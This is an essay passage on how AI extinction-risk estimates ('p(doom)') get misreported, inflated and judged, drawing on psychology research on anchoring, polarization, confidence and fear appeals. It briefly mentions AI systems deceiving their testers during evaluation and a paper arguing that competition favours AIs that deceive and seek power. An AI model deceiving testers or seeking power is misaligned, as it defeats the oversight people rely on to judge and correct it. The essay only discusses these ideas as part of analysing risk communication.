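Others suspected marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public. This is a poor explanation of Coxon's conduct. He told Axios that he had left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, adds that the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. They are therefore unlikely to have invented the danger to sell a product, although commercial motives could still affect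 how often they mention it.

### How the figure lost its terms

Journalists changed the lower bound, the speaker and the time period in Hubinger's claim. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) changed "over 10%" to "10%" in its headline, which makes Hubinger sound less worried than he may be. The article itself quotes him correctly.

The Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) quotes Hubinger correctly near the top but much later attributes the figure to Coxon, with the words "10% was Coxon talking". The Canadian newspaper L'Express went further, reporting that Coxon had said he was convinced of a 10% probability within ten years. The mistake was easy to make because the two men's posts were widely shown together.

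The change of period matters more. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", meaning about 2030, and Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", meaning 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's words but then describes them as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% risk over ten years would be about 4% by the end of 2030, so moving the deadline without changing the percentage more than doubles the risk claimed for those years. The headline of Chen (2026), *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, gets the speaker, the bound and the period wrong, although the summary below it attributes the right figure and period to Hubinger.

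Other reports changed how certain people appeared to be, or how many appeared to hold a view. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* presented Coxon's report of his colleagues' beliefs as his own claim in its headline. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* left the probability out of its headline and described the companies as "knowing" that AI could kill everyone. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* said some experts "privately" fear a double-digit risk, apparently combining Hubinger's public number with Coxon's remark about private fears.

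Coxon's own timeline also seemed to shorten. International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* says he "tightened the clock" in later interviews, citing his statement to The Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. But losing control of AI is a different event from extinction and would presumably come before it, so he could have held both views all along.

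Christiano's *My views on “doom”* (2023) says that the question has many versions, so it gives separate figures, such as 46% for a messed-up future and 20% for most humans dying. Six days later The Independent ran the headline "ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'". Christiano had recently told the podcast Bankless that the overall chance of doom might be about even, but readers who took "doom" to mean most humans dying saw a figure two and a half times his estimate. The headline also called him ChatGPT's creator, although he had left OpenAI almost two years before it released ChatGPT.

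### Choosing whom to quote

No published study appears to have measured whether p(doom) figures escalate. Psychologists and economists have tested several processes that could have this effect, but mostly on other topics, so the evidence that these processes raise p(doom) figures is indirect.

The figures journalists quote can become more extreme without anyone changing their mind. Suppose one AI researcher in twenty would put the probability of extinction above 90%. A journalist who calls one at random has a 5% chance of hearing such a figure. If fifty of them have posted their figures online and she quotes the highest, the chance that it exceeds 90% is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. As more people publish estimates, the highest one tends to rise.

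Lists of famous people's estimates differ greatly from surveys. Shendruk prints five estimates, two of them above 80%, whereas about three quarters of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2024 survey answered 25% or less. L'Express introduces the subject with estimates of 0.1%, 10% and 100%. These lists don't prove that journalists choose people for their numbers, because Elon Musk would be on most lists whatever he said. Hubinger's figure in September is also a partial counterexample, because it was far from the highest available and became news because of his job.

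### Numbers already in circulation

People estimating something unfamiliar tend to stay close to any number they have just seen. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, reports the best-known demonstration. Participants watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They then said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

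It is more reasonable to be influenced by a published p(doom) than by the spin of a wheel, but the same anchoring could keep figures like 10% and 20% in circulation long after people have forgotten where they came from. *Why I think P(AI doom) ≈ 20%* settles on 20% but calls 10% and 30% equally defensible. It also invites hesitant newcomers to pick 5% as a "starting point", although its author increasingly doubts that 5% is defensible.

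Anchoring pulls estimates towards a figure already in circulation. If that figure is 10%, someone inclined to say 0.1% will move up and someone inclined to say 90% will move down. Anchoring therefore explains why a guess becomes a standard figure better than it explains why figures rise.

### Discussion among people who agree

When people who lean the same way discuss a question, they usually end up leaning further. Psychologists call this *group polarization*. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie tested it in Colorado (*What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, 2007). They brought together small groups of residents in liberal Boulder and, separately, in conservative Colorado Springs. The participants rated from 1 to 10 how strongly they agreed that the United States should sign a treaty on global warming, discussed it, and then rated it again in private. Boulder's average rose from 9.19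 to 9.44, although it had little room to rise. The average in Colorado Springs fell from 5.13 to 2.97.

Discussion can have a larger effect on amounts of money. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman ran more than 500 mock juries for *Deliberating About Dollars* (2000). In 27% of cases, the jury's award matched or exceeded the highest award any member had favoured beforehand. Unlike a probability, however, a dollar award has no upper limit.

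One explanation is that members of a like-minded group mostly hear new arguments for the side they already favour. Changing one's mind in response to new arguments is sensible, but a careful person would allow for her friends being unlikely to offer opposing ones. Another explanation is that people want to be at least as committed as the rest of the group, but that desire is not evidence that the risk is higher.

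Forums and AI companies are plausible places for this to happen, because many of the people in them chose to be there for similar reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament instead put worried experts and sceptical forecasters in the same teams, and hardly anyone's estimates moved in either direction. Nobody seems to have run the most important comparison, in which some teams contain only worried people and others only sceptics.

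### One piece of evidence, counted several times

Deferring to someone better informed is often wise, but it can inflate estimates when a third person treats the two as independent witnesses. Suppose four people all start with a 50% estimate of extinction. A researcher finds evidence that is four times as likely if extinction is coming as if it isn't, so she moves to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Her colleague has no other evidence and adopts her figure. A journalist treats their two figures as independent evidence and multiplies 4 by 4 to get odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. A reader who makes the same mistake with all three reaches 4 × 4 × 16 = 256 to 1, or 99.6%, even though the only evidence is the researcher's, which justifies 80%.

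In a laboratory experiment for *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), the economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann asked participants to estimate an unknown number from several reports, some of which already had the same source's information averaged into them. Many participants ignored the overlap and counted that information more than once, so their estimates moved too far towards the shared source.

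Marcus calls Hubinger's September reply to Coxon "corroborating evidence", and it strongly supports Coxon's claim that people building AI believe it could kill everyone. It is much weaker evidence that the belief is true, because two colleagues at one company have probably read the same arguments and seen the same experiments. The same is true of the statement by Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, who also confirmed that many researchers think this way.

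### Rivalry between advisers

Advisers competing for an audience may also become more extreme. Joseph Radzevick and Don Moore tested this in *Competing to be certain (but wrong)* (2011). Volunteers earned money by guessing people's weights from photographs, and in each of eight rounds they could buy advice from one of four other volunteers. Before choosing, buyers saw how confident each adviser was but not which weight the adviser had picked. The more confident advisers sold more advice, and advisers gave increasingly precise answers over the rounds. This escalation disappeared when each buyer had only one adviser to buy from.

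Buyers learned to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence was stronger. The pressure to sound confident could be worse with extinction, because nobody ever finds out who was wrong. But the advisers were volunteers selling guesses to strangers for small sums, while a researcher who overstates a risk may lose the respect of colleagues.

The evidence that people compete over their p(doom) figures is only anecdotal. Talking Points Memo imagined researchers announcing "I'm a 50+ guy!" and others choosing 27% to stand out, but it was mocking how insiders talk. Hubinger's estimate of "over 10%" does not suggest that he was competing to sound certain.

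### The same pressures near zero

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, puts the risk of extinction from AI at 0%. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he argues that AI is a machine and has no more reason than a toaster to come alive and want to kill us. Zero is a more extreme probability than any of Yampolskiy's figures. The software engineer Grady Booch compared the risk to the chance that all the oxygen in his room would move to one corner and suffocate him.

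The same pressures that can push worried people towards 100% can push sceptics towards zero. A journalist who wants a sceptic for balance will find 0% more quotable than 2%. Investors who spend their time with other investors mostly hear why the worriers are wrong, and if three of them rely on the same argument, an onlooker may count it three times. An adviser competing for a minister's attention also has a simpler message if they say the risk is zero.

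Worried people can also be under pressure to state low figures. Coxon says that senior researchers soften their language for the press and express more fear in private, and Hinton has said that he usually keeps his own figure of over 50% to himself. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* describes correspondence with researchers in 2017 that suggested over 80% of specialists put the risk above 10%. At that time, 80,000 Hours was giving the public a range that excluded such figures. The correspondence was private and not a survey, but a rise in published figures could partly be people starting to say what they already thought.

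### Telling escalation from learning

A person's figure may rise because she has learned something, but a change of that kind can't be predictable. If she puts the risk of extinction at 10% today, the average of the figures she might hold next year, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, must also be 10%. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that next year's evidence will raise her figure to 30%, she must expect it to fall to 5% otherwise, because 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.1. If she is sure her figure will be 20% next year, it should be 20% now.

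Many people expect to be more frightened of AI once they see very capable systems up close. Carlsmith's 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* argues that if they can already foresee this, they should be more worried today. The same argument counts against the advice to pick 5% as a starting point if the newcomer expects to revise that figure upwards.

The rule also limits how often large rises should happen. The chance that a credence of p ever rises to q can't be more than p ÷ q. Someone at 20% should therefore give herself at most a one in four chance of ever reaching 80%. If the chance were higher, those futures alone would bring her average future credence above 20%, and her credence can't fall below zero in the other futures to offset them.

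A rise in one person's estimate proves little, because unlikely things happen. A rise in many people's estimates at once doesn't prove much either, since they have all watched the same AI systems improve. In a proper test, the same people would estimate the probability of the same event, with the same deadline, repeatedly over years, and would record beforehand how they expected their estimates to change. AI Impacts' surveys can't provide this, because each one has a different set of researchers as respondents.

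The deadline has to stay fixed because the period covered by a phrase like "within the next decade" moves forward every year. If someone thinks the danger will start in 2035, a ten-year estimate made in September 2026 covers less than two dangerous years, while one made in September 2032 covers more than seven. Hubinger's figure could therefore rise over the coming years in a way he fully expects, without any mistake on his part.

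### Whose figures have changed

Dan Hendrycks raised his estimate of the probability of "doom" from about 20% in 2021 to over 80% in 2023, a sixteenfold increase in the odds. His 2023 paper *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* suggests a reason. It argues that competition between companies and between armies will favour AI systems that deceive people and gain power, and by 2023 that competition was speeding up. But the paper doesn't derive his figure, and he didn't define "doom", so readers can't tell how much of the rise came from new evidence.

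In May 2023, Hinton explained his change of mind to The New York Times, saying he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and no longer did. Since then, his public estimate of extinction risk has changed much less than the headlines suggest. In December 2024, a BBC radio interviewer asked whether he had changed his estimate of one in ten, and he replied, "Not really, 10% to 20%." The programme's guest editor, the former chancellor Sajid Javid, said the estimate was going up. Hinton replied, "If anything," and The Guardian reported in its headline that he had shortened the odds. He had given the same range at METR six months earlier, and the 10% he endorsed in his more recent BBC interview is within it.

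The best-documented rise is in Liam Robins's estimate. He first multiplied the probabilities of eleven claims and got about 37.5%. That seemed far too high to him, so he lowered it to account for possible biases and factors his model had missed. *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* has the result in its title, although his later post gives it as 3.38%. That later post, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, came a year afterward and gives two reasons for the increase, one of which is that he had raised his probabilities for some of the eleven claims. Readers can look up which ones he changed and decide whether the year's events justified it. The original markdown deserves as much attention as the claims, because it cut his odds by a factor of at least 17. Halving that factor would have nearly doubled his first published figure, even with the same probabilities for every claim.

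## Whether confident forecasters are believed, before and after events test them

Liam Robins published the probabilities behind his p(doom), so readers can use them to judge his estimate. Most people who hear a p(doom) can't judge it this way and have to decide how much to trust the speaker. Shendruk complains that when a well-known expert gives a p(doom), only the expert's reputation supports it.

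In experiments with stock tips, court testimony and guesses about strangers' weights, confidence often made speakers more persuasive, but it counted against them once listeners learned the speakers were wrong. Someone who predicts human extinction may keep this advantage for longer than most, because nobody can check the prediction in time to act on it. Listeners can still judge that person by how earlier doomsday predictions turned out, or by whether the person acts as if the prediction were true.

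### The confidence heuristic

The *confidence heuristic* is the habit of taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Paul Price and Eric Stone named it in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). In their three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisers who gave the probability that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other was overconfident, giving perhaps 95% where the first gave 70%.

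Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001) describes an early version of the study, which used 24 stocks and in which both advisers made the same number of correct predictions. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one. Most of them also thought he knew more.

People who know a subject well tend to be surer of their answers, although the link can be weak. It is therefore often sensible for listeners with nothing else to go on to give some weight to a speaker's confidence. But confidence misleads them when speakers can gain by sounding surer than they are, as advisers competing for customers can.

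Some listeners are more sceptical. Palmeira and Heath's *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (2025) reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation is fairly certain. Such people might well think less of someone who claims to be 99.9% sure about superintelligence. But Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that students who enjoy thinking hard were more drawn to the overconfident adviser. The difference may arise because people who enjoy thinking don't necessarily stop to question their first impressions. Either way, an educated audience may not see through false certainty.

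### When mistakes come to light

*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) reports two experiments by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues on what happens when listeners catch a confident speaker in a mistake. Jarrett (2007) describes them in more detail in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. In one, 48 students read a transcript from a theft trial. Those whose witness was "absolutely sure" found the testimony more credible than those whose witness admitted some doubt. But half the students read a version in which the witness was wrong by an hour and a half about when the thief had left the room, and they found the doubtful witness more credible.

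In the other experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. They initially believed the confident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about an unrelated detail, what they were doing earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. Similarly, if someone is certain that AI will kill everyone and equally certain about what AI will do next year, being wrong about next year could make people doubt the extinction claim too.

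It makes sense for a mistake to hurt a confident speaker's credibility more. If a witness is 70% sure of each of ten statements, listeners should expect about three to be wrong. If she is absolutely sure of all ten, a single mistake shows that her certainty is unreliable. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded from two further experiments that credibility depends on whether speakers were justified in their beliefs. This kind of judgement seems to develop with age. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults found informants less credible when their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, but children of five and six did not.

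Outside a laboratory, checking someone's accuracy is often difficult or expensive. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) varied how easily volunteers could check an adviser's accuracy. The volunteers guessed people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs, and could revise their guesses after receiving advice from a fictional adviser who had supposedly seen full-body pictures. The adviser gave a ten-pound range and expressed either about 95% or about 30% confidence in it.

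In the first study, 184 volunteers learned the true weights for the first five photographs. Confidence raised the adviser's average credibility rating from 3.67 to 4.00 when he had been right, but lowered it from 2.84 to 2.23 when he had been off by 20 to 40 pounds.

The second study had 377 volunteers. Some learned how accurate their adviser had been, some never learned, and others could find out by giving up one of the lottery tickets they were earning. The table shows how far volunteers moved, on average, from their own first guess towards the advice, with 100% meaning they adopted it completely.

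| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Adviser about 95% confident | Adviser about 30% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% |
| For sale | 77% | 54% |
| None | 93% | 60% |

When feedback was free, the difference between confident and unconfident advisers was small enough to be due to chance. It was much larger when volunteers had to pay for feedback or couldn't get any. Confidence also discouraged checking. 35% of volunteers with a confident adviser ever bought feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident one.

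Confident speakers may influence people more than people admit. Volunteers who couldn't check whether confident advisers were right rated their credibility at 3.54 on average, well below the 4.41 from volunteers who knew the advisers were right. But both groups followed the advice about equally closely. A survey that measures only whether people trust someone who predicts extinction might therefore miss some of that person's influence.

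These volunteers had good reason to defer, since they knew their adviser had seen a better photograph. Readers of a post about human extinction may doubt that the writer has better evidence than they do.

### Unsure speakers and uncertain forecasts

A speaker can give an uncertain forecast without sounding unsure of herself. "The risk is about 10%" and "I'm not sure, maybe 10%" contain the same number, but the second speaker sounds less competent. Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons separated uncertainty in the advice from uncertainty in the adviser in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), using 11 studies with 4,806 participants. People thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of advisers who gave a numerical probability or a range, or who called one outcome more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, participants more often picked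 the one whose advice was uncertain.

The one exception, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*, was that participants disliked it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably".

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, measured whether people followed advice rather than whether they liked the adviser. They ran 12 studies with 17,615 participants, who earned money for accurate predictions, mostly of sports results. After making a prediction, participants saw a best guess from an adviser, usually a statistical model. For example, the guess might be that two American football teams would score 45 points in total. Half the participants also saw a range, such as a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60. In all but one study, those who saw the range were at least slightly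 more likely to follow the advice, although some of the differences could have been due to chance.

Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a range helps people notice when their own guess is unreasonable. For example, someone who expected 70 points learns that 70 is well outside the likely range. Joseph Carlsmith's range of about 1% to 40% for existential catastrophe could do the same for a reader who had assumed the risk was zero. However, nobody in these studies saw a range for a probability, let alone one as wide as this.

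Stating uncertainty only in words reduces trust more than giving a numerical range. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, gave 4,249 people short texts about figures such as British unemployment. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a range, and some read that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Across four experiments, the range reduced trust in the figure by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and the wording reduced it by 0.55. Trust in the people who produced the figure fell by 0.21 standard deviations with the wording and hardly at all with the range.

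The researchers then tested this on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers of a real article about unemployment. Some read that the rate was 3.9%, and others read that it was an estimated 3.9%, with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem less certain but didn't measurably reduce trust in it or in the statisticians. People's views on immigration didn't change how they reacted to uncertainty about migration figures.

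A later study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, again found that admitting uncertainty without quantifying it lowered trust in the information, but the effect on trust in the source was inconsistent. Individual reactions also vary more than the averages suggest. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes research on official estimates of health risks in which between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

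These findings are evidence against the idea that people who warn about AI must sound certain of doom to be believed. Evan Hubinger stated a lower bound on a probability, ">10% within the next decade", without apology, and audiences in these studies were comfortable with roughly that kind of advice. Geoffrey Hinton's remark that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate may well be true, but it is more like the wording that made audiences trust the statisticians less.

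None of these experiments showed people the same AI warning with 10% in one version and 99% in another, then measured their trust in the speaker. The result of such a test is hard to predict. The confidence heuristic suggests that people would trust the 99% version more. But people also tend to distrust claims that are far from what they already believe or that they hope are false, and both tendencies would hurt the 99% version more. Isaac King's theory is that any number for extinction sounds odd to the public, which would make both versions do badly, so the test would also need a version with no number.

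### Deadlines that have passed

A doomsday forecast with a date is tested if that date arrives. Rode and Fischbeck studied such forecasts about climate change in *Apocalypse now?* (2021), and their *List of Climate-Related Apocalyptic Predictions* (2019) contains 79 by public figures. According to Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of the study, 48 of the dates had passed by the end of 2020, and about 43% of the forecasts did not mention uncertainty.

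Rode and Fischbeck found that forecasts had a smaller online presence when the forecaster mentioned uncertainty. Scientists mentioned it far more often than other people, so the public mostly encountered the less careful forecasts. But a celebrity's forecast would spread further than a scientist's regardless of its content, so this doesn't show that the uncertainty itself put people off. Rode and Fischbeck also argue that scientists who try to appear unanimous make a catastrophe sound more serious but damage their own credibility.

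Shendruk points out that religions have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years and have been wrong every time. That record is a good reason to distrust religious prophecy, but it is less informative than it looks because, as Rode and Fischbeck note, people only ever see apocalyptic forecasts fail.

How much trust a forecaster should lose when her deadline passes depends on the probability she gave. Suppose a listener is 80% sure that a forecaster understands AI risk, and would put the risk of extinction over the next ten years at 5% if she doesn't. If she said 99% and humanity survives the decade, the listener's trust in her should fall from 80% to about 4%. If she said 10%, it should fall only to about 79%. If she then gave 10% for each of the following two decades and humanity survived both, it should still be about 77%.

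Real listeners may be less forgiving and treat every warning that comes to nothing as a false alarm. The best evidence on false alarms comes from tornadoes, because about three quarters of tornado warnings in the United States are false. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that tornadoes killed 12% to 29% more people where the recent false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher. This is presumably because fewer people had taken shelter.

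Surveys have found false alarms to be less of a problem. For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto questioned 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The actual false alarm rate in a person's county didn't predict whether they took protective action, and people had little idea what that rate was. What people tell a survey may differ from what they do when the siren sounds, so I would give more weight to the data on deaths. But places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that Simmons and Sutter couldn't measure.

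In a laboratory study by LeClerc and Joslyn, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), participants decided whether to salt a town's roads on cold nights. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no clear difference to how often they followed the advice. Telling them the probability of freezing did make a difference, and it also improved their decisions. This supports giving the public a probability, but the participants could compare theirs with the weather night after night. People can also check tornado warnings, about a quarter of which come true, whereas warnings of extinction can't build up a record of successes.

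The best-known study of believers after a failed prediction is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes a small group led by Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago and said that beings from another planet had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954. The researchers had observers secretly join the group. According to the book, when no flood came, committed members became keener to win converts, because gaining supporters eased the discomfort of having been wrong.

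Thomas Kelly disputes this account in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), which draws on newly unsealed archives. He argues that members were already seeking converts before the date, and that afterwards Martin recanted and the group soon broke up. He also reports that the researchers interfered with the group, and that Riecken posed as a spiritual authority. If Kelly is right, *When Prophecy Fails* is very poor evidence that a failed prediction makes believers more fervent. Even the original account covered only a handful of committed members, whereas a public warning has to persuade people who don't already believe it.

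### Claims without a deadline

Unlike Martin's prediction, which failed on a particular morning, the claim in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book has no date. It would be false if somebody built superintelligence with present methods and people survived, so it can be disproved only by doing what Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to prevent. If governments follow their advice, nobody will find out whether the claim was true, and many people may remember it as a false alarm. Many people now remember the millennium bug that way, although programmers spent years fixing it.

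If every observation seems to support a prediction, the prediction is hard to refute but easier to dismiss, because sceptics may become especially suspicious of it. A pessimist might treat an AI system's misbehaviour during testing as evidence that it is dangerous, and its good behaviour as a possible sign that it is deceiving its testers. *Not Even Wrong*, the title of Cosmos Institute's essay on p(doom), is a physicist's insult for ideas that are too vague to test.

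A forecaster can't consistently count both good and bad behaviour by an AI in a test as evidence of doom. Suppose he is 90% sure of doom, and thinks the AI would misbehave with 80% probability if doom is coming and 40% if it isn't. Misbehaviour should raise his estimate to about 95%, and good behaviour should lower it to 75%. If he thinks good behaviour is no evidence either way, he must think the same of misbehaviour. A forecaster who says in advance which results would lower his estimate gives listeners something to check long before anyone builds superintelligence.

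### Warning about AI while building it

In his post, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10%, though he was working for a company that builds it. A reader might conclude that he doesn't really believe the number, or that he doesn't care enough about the risk.

The usual reply is that other companies would build superintelligence anyway, so it is better to have careful people among the leaders. If an Anthropic researcher thinks the risk is 10% with the company in the race and would be 12% without it, his job is consistent with his belief. But the listener cannot check the 12%, and the researcher's salary and shares make it convenient for him to believe.

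The closest evidence on how audiences react to such conduct comes from climate research. In *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice* (2016), Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber asked people online to judge a fictional climate researcher. Participants found him less credible if he had a large carbon footprint, and were less willing to cut their own energy use on his advice. These effects were larger for heavy energy use at home than for flying.

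In a follow-up, *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (2019), a communicator's large carbon footprint also reduced support for the public policies he advocated. His credibility largely recovered if he had since reduced his own energy use. Participants were reacting to short descriptions of invented people and only said what they intended to do.

People held the researcher's heating bill against them even though one person's energy use makes almost no difference to the climate. A leading AI company might make a real difference to whether superintelligence arrives, so people might judge its staff more harshly. But AI researchers learn things at work that outsiders can't, so some listeners may trust them more. The climate studies can't show which effect would be larger.

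People can show that they hold a belief by giving something up for it. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested, and Soares says he has stopped saving for retirement. Hinton resigned from Google in 2023, though Harford notes that Hinton cited his age as well as the danger. These sacrifices are good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. One of Dorothy Martin's followers, a doctor, lost his university job because of his beliefs about the flood.

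### The suspicion that warnings are marketing

When people at AI companies warn of extinction, many listeners suspect a sales pitch, because saying a product could end the world makes it sound powerful, which appeals to investors. Shendruk thinks the hype very likely benefits somebody and distracts people from harms that AI is already causing. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, lists more than 1,600 incidents. In one case Shendruk describes, scammers used fake videos of the Canadian prime minister to take almost $1 million from an 86-year-old woman.

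In a 2023 essay, Marc Andreessen calls some people who want AI rules "bootleggers", after the smugglers who profited when the United States banned alcohol. He argues that company heads talk up the danger because strict rules would keep out smaller competitors. Harford makes the milder observation that people make predictions for many reasons besides accuracy, including to get attention.

Commercial motives can't explain why so many people with nothing to sell give the same warning. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban the technology, and the leaders of AI companies were worried before they had companies. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence would also do little to promote the company. People who dismiss the risk can have commercial interests too. Andreessen puts it at zero, and his firm invests in AI companies. Campaigners also have an interest in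 alarm, because it sells books and brings in donations.

A warning from someone with a motive to exaggerate is weaker evidence, though it may still be true. Suppose a listener puts the risk of extinction at 10%. She thinks an AI company would warn the public with 90% probability if the danger were real, and with 60% probability if it weren't, because warnings attract investors. A warning should then raise her estimate only to about 14%. If she thought the second probability was 10%, the warning should raise her estimate to 50%. Much of the argument about marketing is over that second probability, and a listener who doesn't know it can still examine the company's reasons.

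## What alarming messages do to motivation: evidence from health and climate

Someone can believe a warning and still do nothing. People who publish a high p(doom) usually hope that others will support a treaty, write to a politician or change what they work on, and some assume that more frightened people will do more. Psychologists have been testing that assumption since the 1950s, first with messages about health and later about climate change. Alarming messages usually persuade people a little, and they work better when they include a remedy that people think would be effective, which a bare claim of near-certain doom does not.

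### Judging the threat, then the remedy

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte published one of the leading theories of how people respond to frightening messages, the *extended parallel process model*. It has three steps:

1. The listener judges the threat. She considers how bad it would be (severity) and how likely it is to affect her (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or remote, she ignores the message.
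2. If the threat seems serious, she becomes afraid and judges what she could do about it. This depends on whether the recommended action would work (*response efficacy*) and whether she could carry it out (*self-efficacy*).
3. If she thinks both are high, she tries to control the danger. If not, she tries to control her fear.

*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* gives examples of both responses. People controlling the danger look for information or plan to get vaccinated, while people controlling their fear avoid the subject, play down the threat or reject the message.

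Calling extinction "almost certain" makes the threat seem greater but can also make any remedy seem hopeless. Suppose a woman believes that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk from 100% to 10%. If she accepts an overall figure of 99%, she must think the ban has only about a 1% chance of happening (0.011 × 10% + 0.989 × 100% ≈ 99%). Her neighbour accepts the same figure because he thinks a ban wouldn't work. On Witte's theory, both are likely to try to reduce their fear rather than the danger.

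"Extinction is almost certain unless governments ban superintelligence" is a different claim, because it covers only the case in which governments don't act. A listener can accept it and still think that a ban is achievable and would work. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is also conditional. A journalist who shortens it to "over 99%" leaves out the condition, which is the part readers could act on.

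Even the woman who accepts the 99% estimate has a reason to act. If campaigning raised the chance of a ban from 1% to 2%, the risk would fall by 0.9 percentage points, which by Gowers's calculation would save over 70 million lives in expectation. But Witte's theory is about how people perceive their chances, and she may not feel that a 2% chance of success is worth years of effort.

### Fear appeals in health campaigns

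A *fear appeal* is a message that tries to persuade people by describing the harm they will suffer if they ignore its advice. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 127 articles covering 27,372 people. Each study compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none. On average, the frightening messages had a small effect, moving attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person who received the frightening message would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

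Tannenbaum and colleagues found evidence that fear appeals are less effective when they don't tell people that the recommended action works or that they can do it. The evidence didn't support the stronger claim that such messages backfire and make people less likely to follow the advice, and the researchers found no other circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfire. Very frightening messages also did no worse than moderately frightening ones.

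Individual experiments varied much more than these averages. In one by Smalec and Klingle, a frightening message with low efficacy moved behaviour 0.60 standard deviations in the wrong direction, while one with high efficacy moved it 1.40 in the right direction. But each comparison had only 22 people. In a study of tetanus vaccination with about twice as many people per comparison, the frightening message worked about equally well with and without a statement about efficacy.

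The finding that fear appeals don't backfire is less reassuring about claims of near-certain doom, because telling people that no remedy works is different from not mentioning one. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) analysed these two kinds of message separately. Only 17 of its 158 comparisons involved a message that cast doubt on the recommended action, probably because researchers consider it unethical to discourage people from protecting their health. Those messages did not do clearly worse than messages that didn't mention efficacy, but with so few comparisons a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

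The same analysis has stronger evidence that frightening messages work better when they offer a remedy. In 19 comparisons, researchers varied what these messages said about the recommended action. People who were told that the action would work, or that it would work and they could do it, scored 0.79 standard deviations higher on intentions and behaviour than people who were given discouraging information or none. Telling people they could do it added little to telling them it would work. This suggests that someone warning about AI should concentrate on showing that political pressure works, since telling people how easy it is to email a politician may add little. However, only one of these studies varied the two kinds of information independently.

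Witte's theory also predicts that frightened people without a remedy will become defensive, and there is some evidence for this. Witte and Allen's *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000) found the most defensive responses when a message combined strong fear with low efficacy. This is compatible with Tannenbaum and colleagues' finding of no backfire, because they combined measures of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and a person who coped with fear by avoiding the subject might just look unpersuaded in their results.

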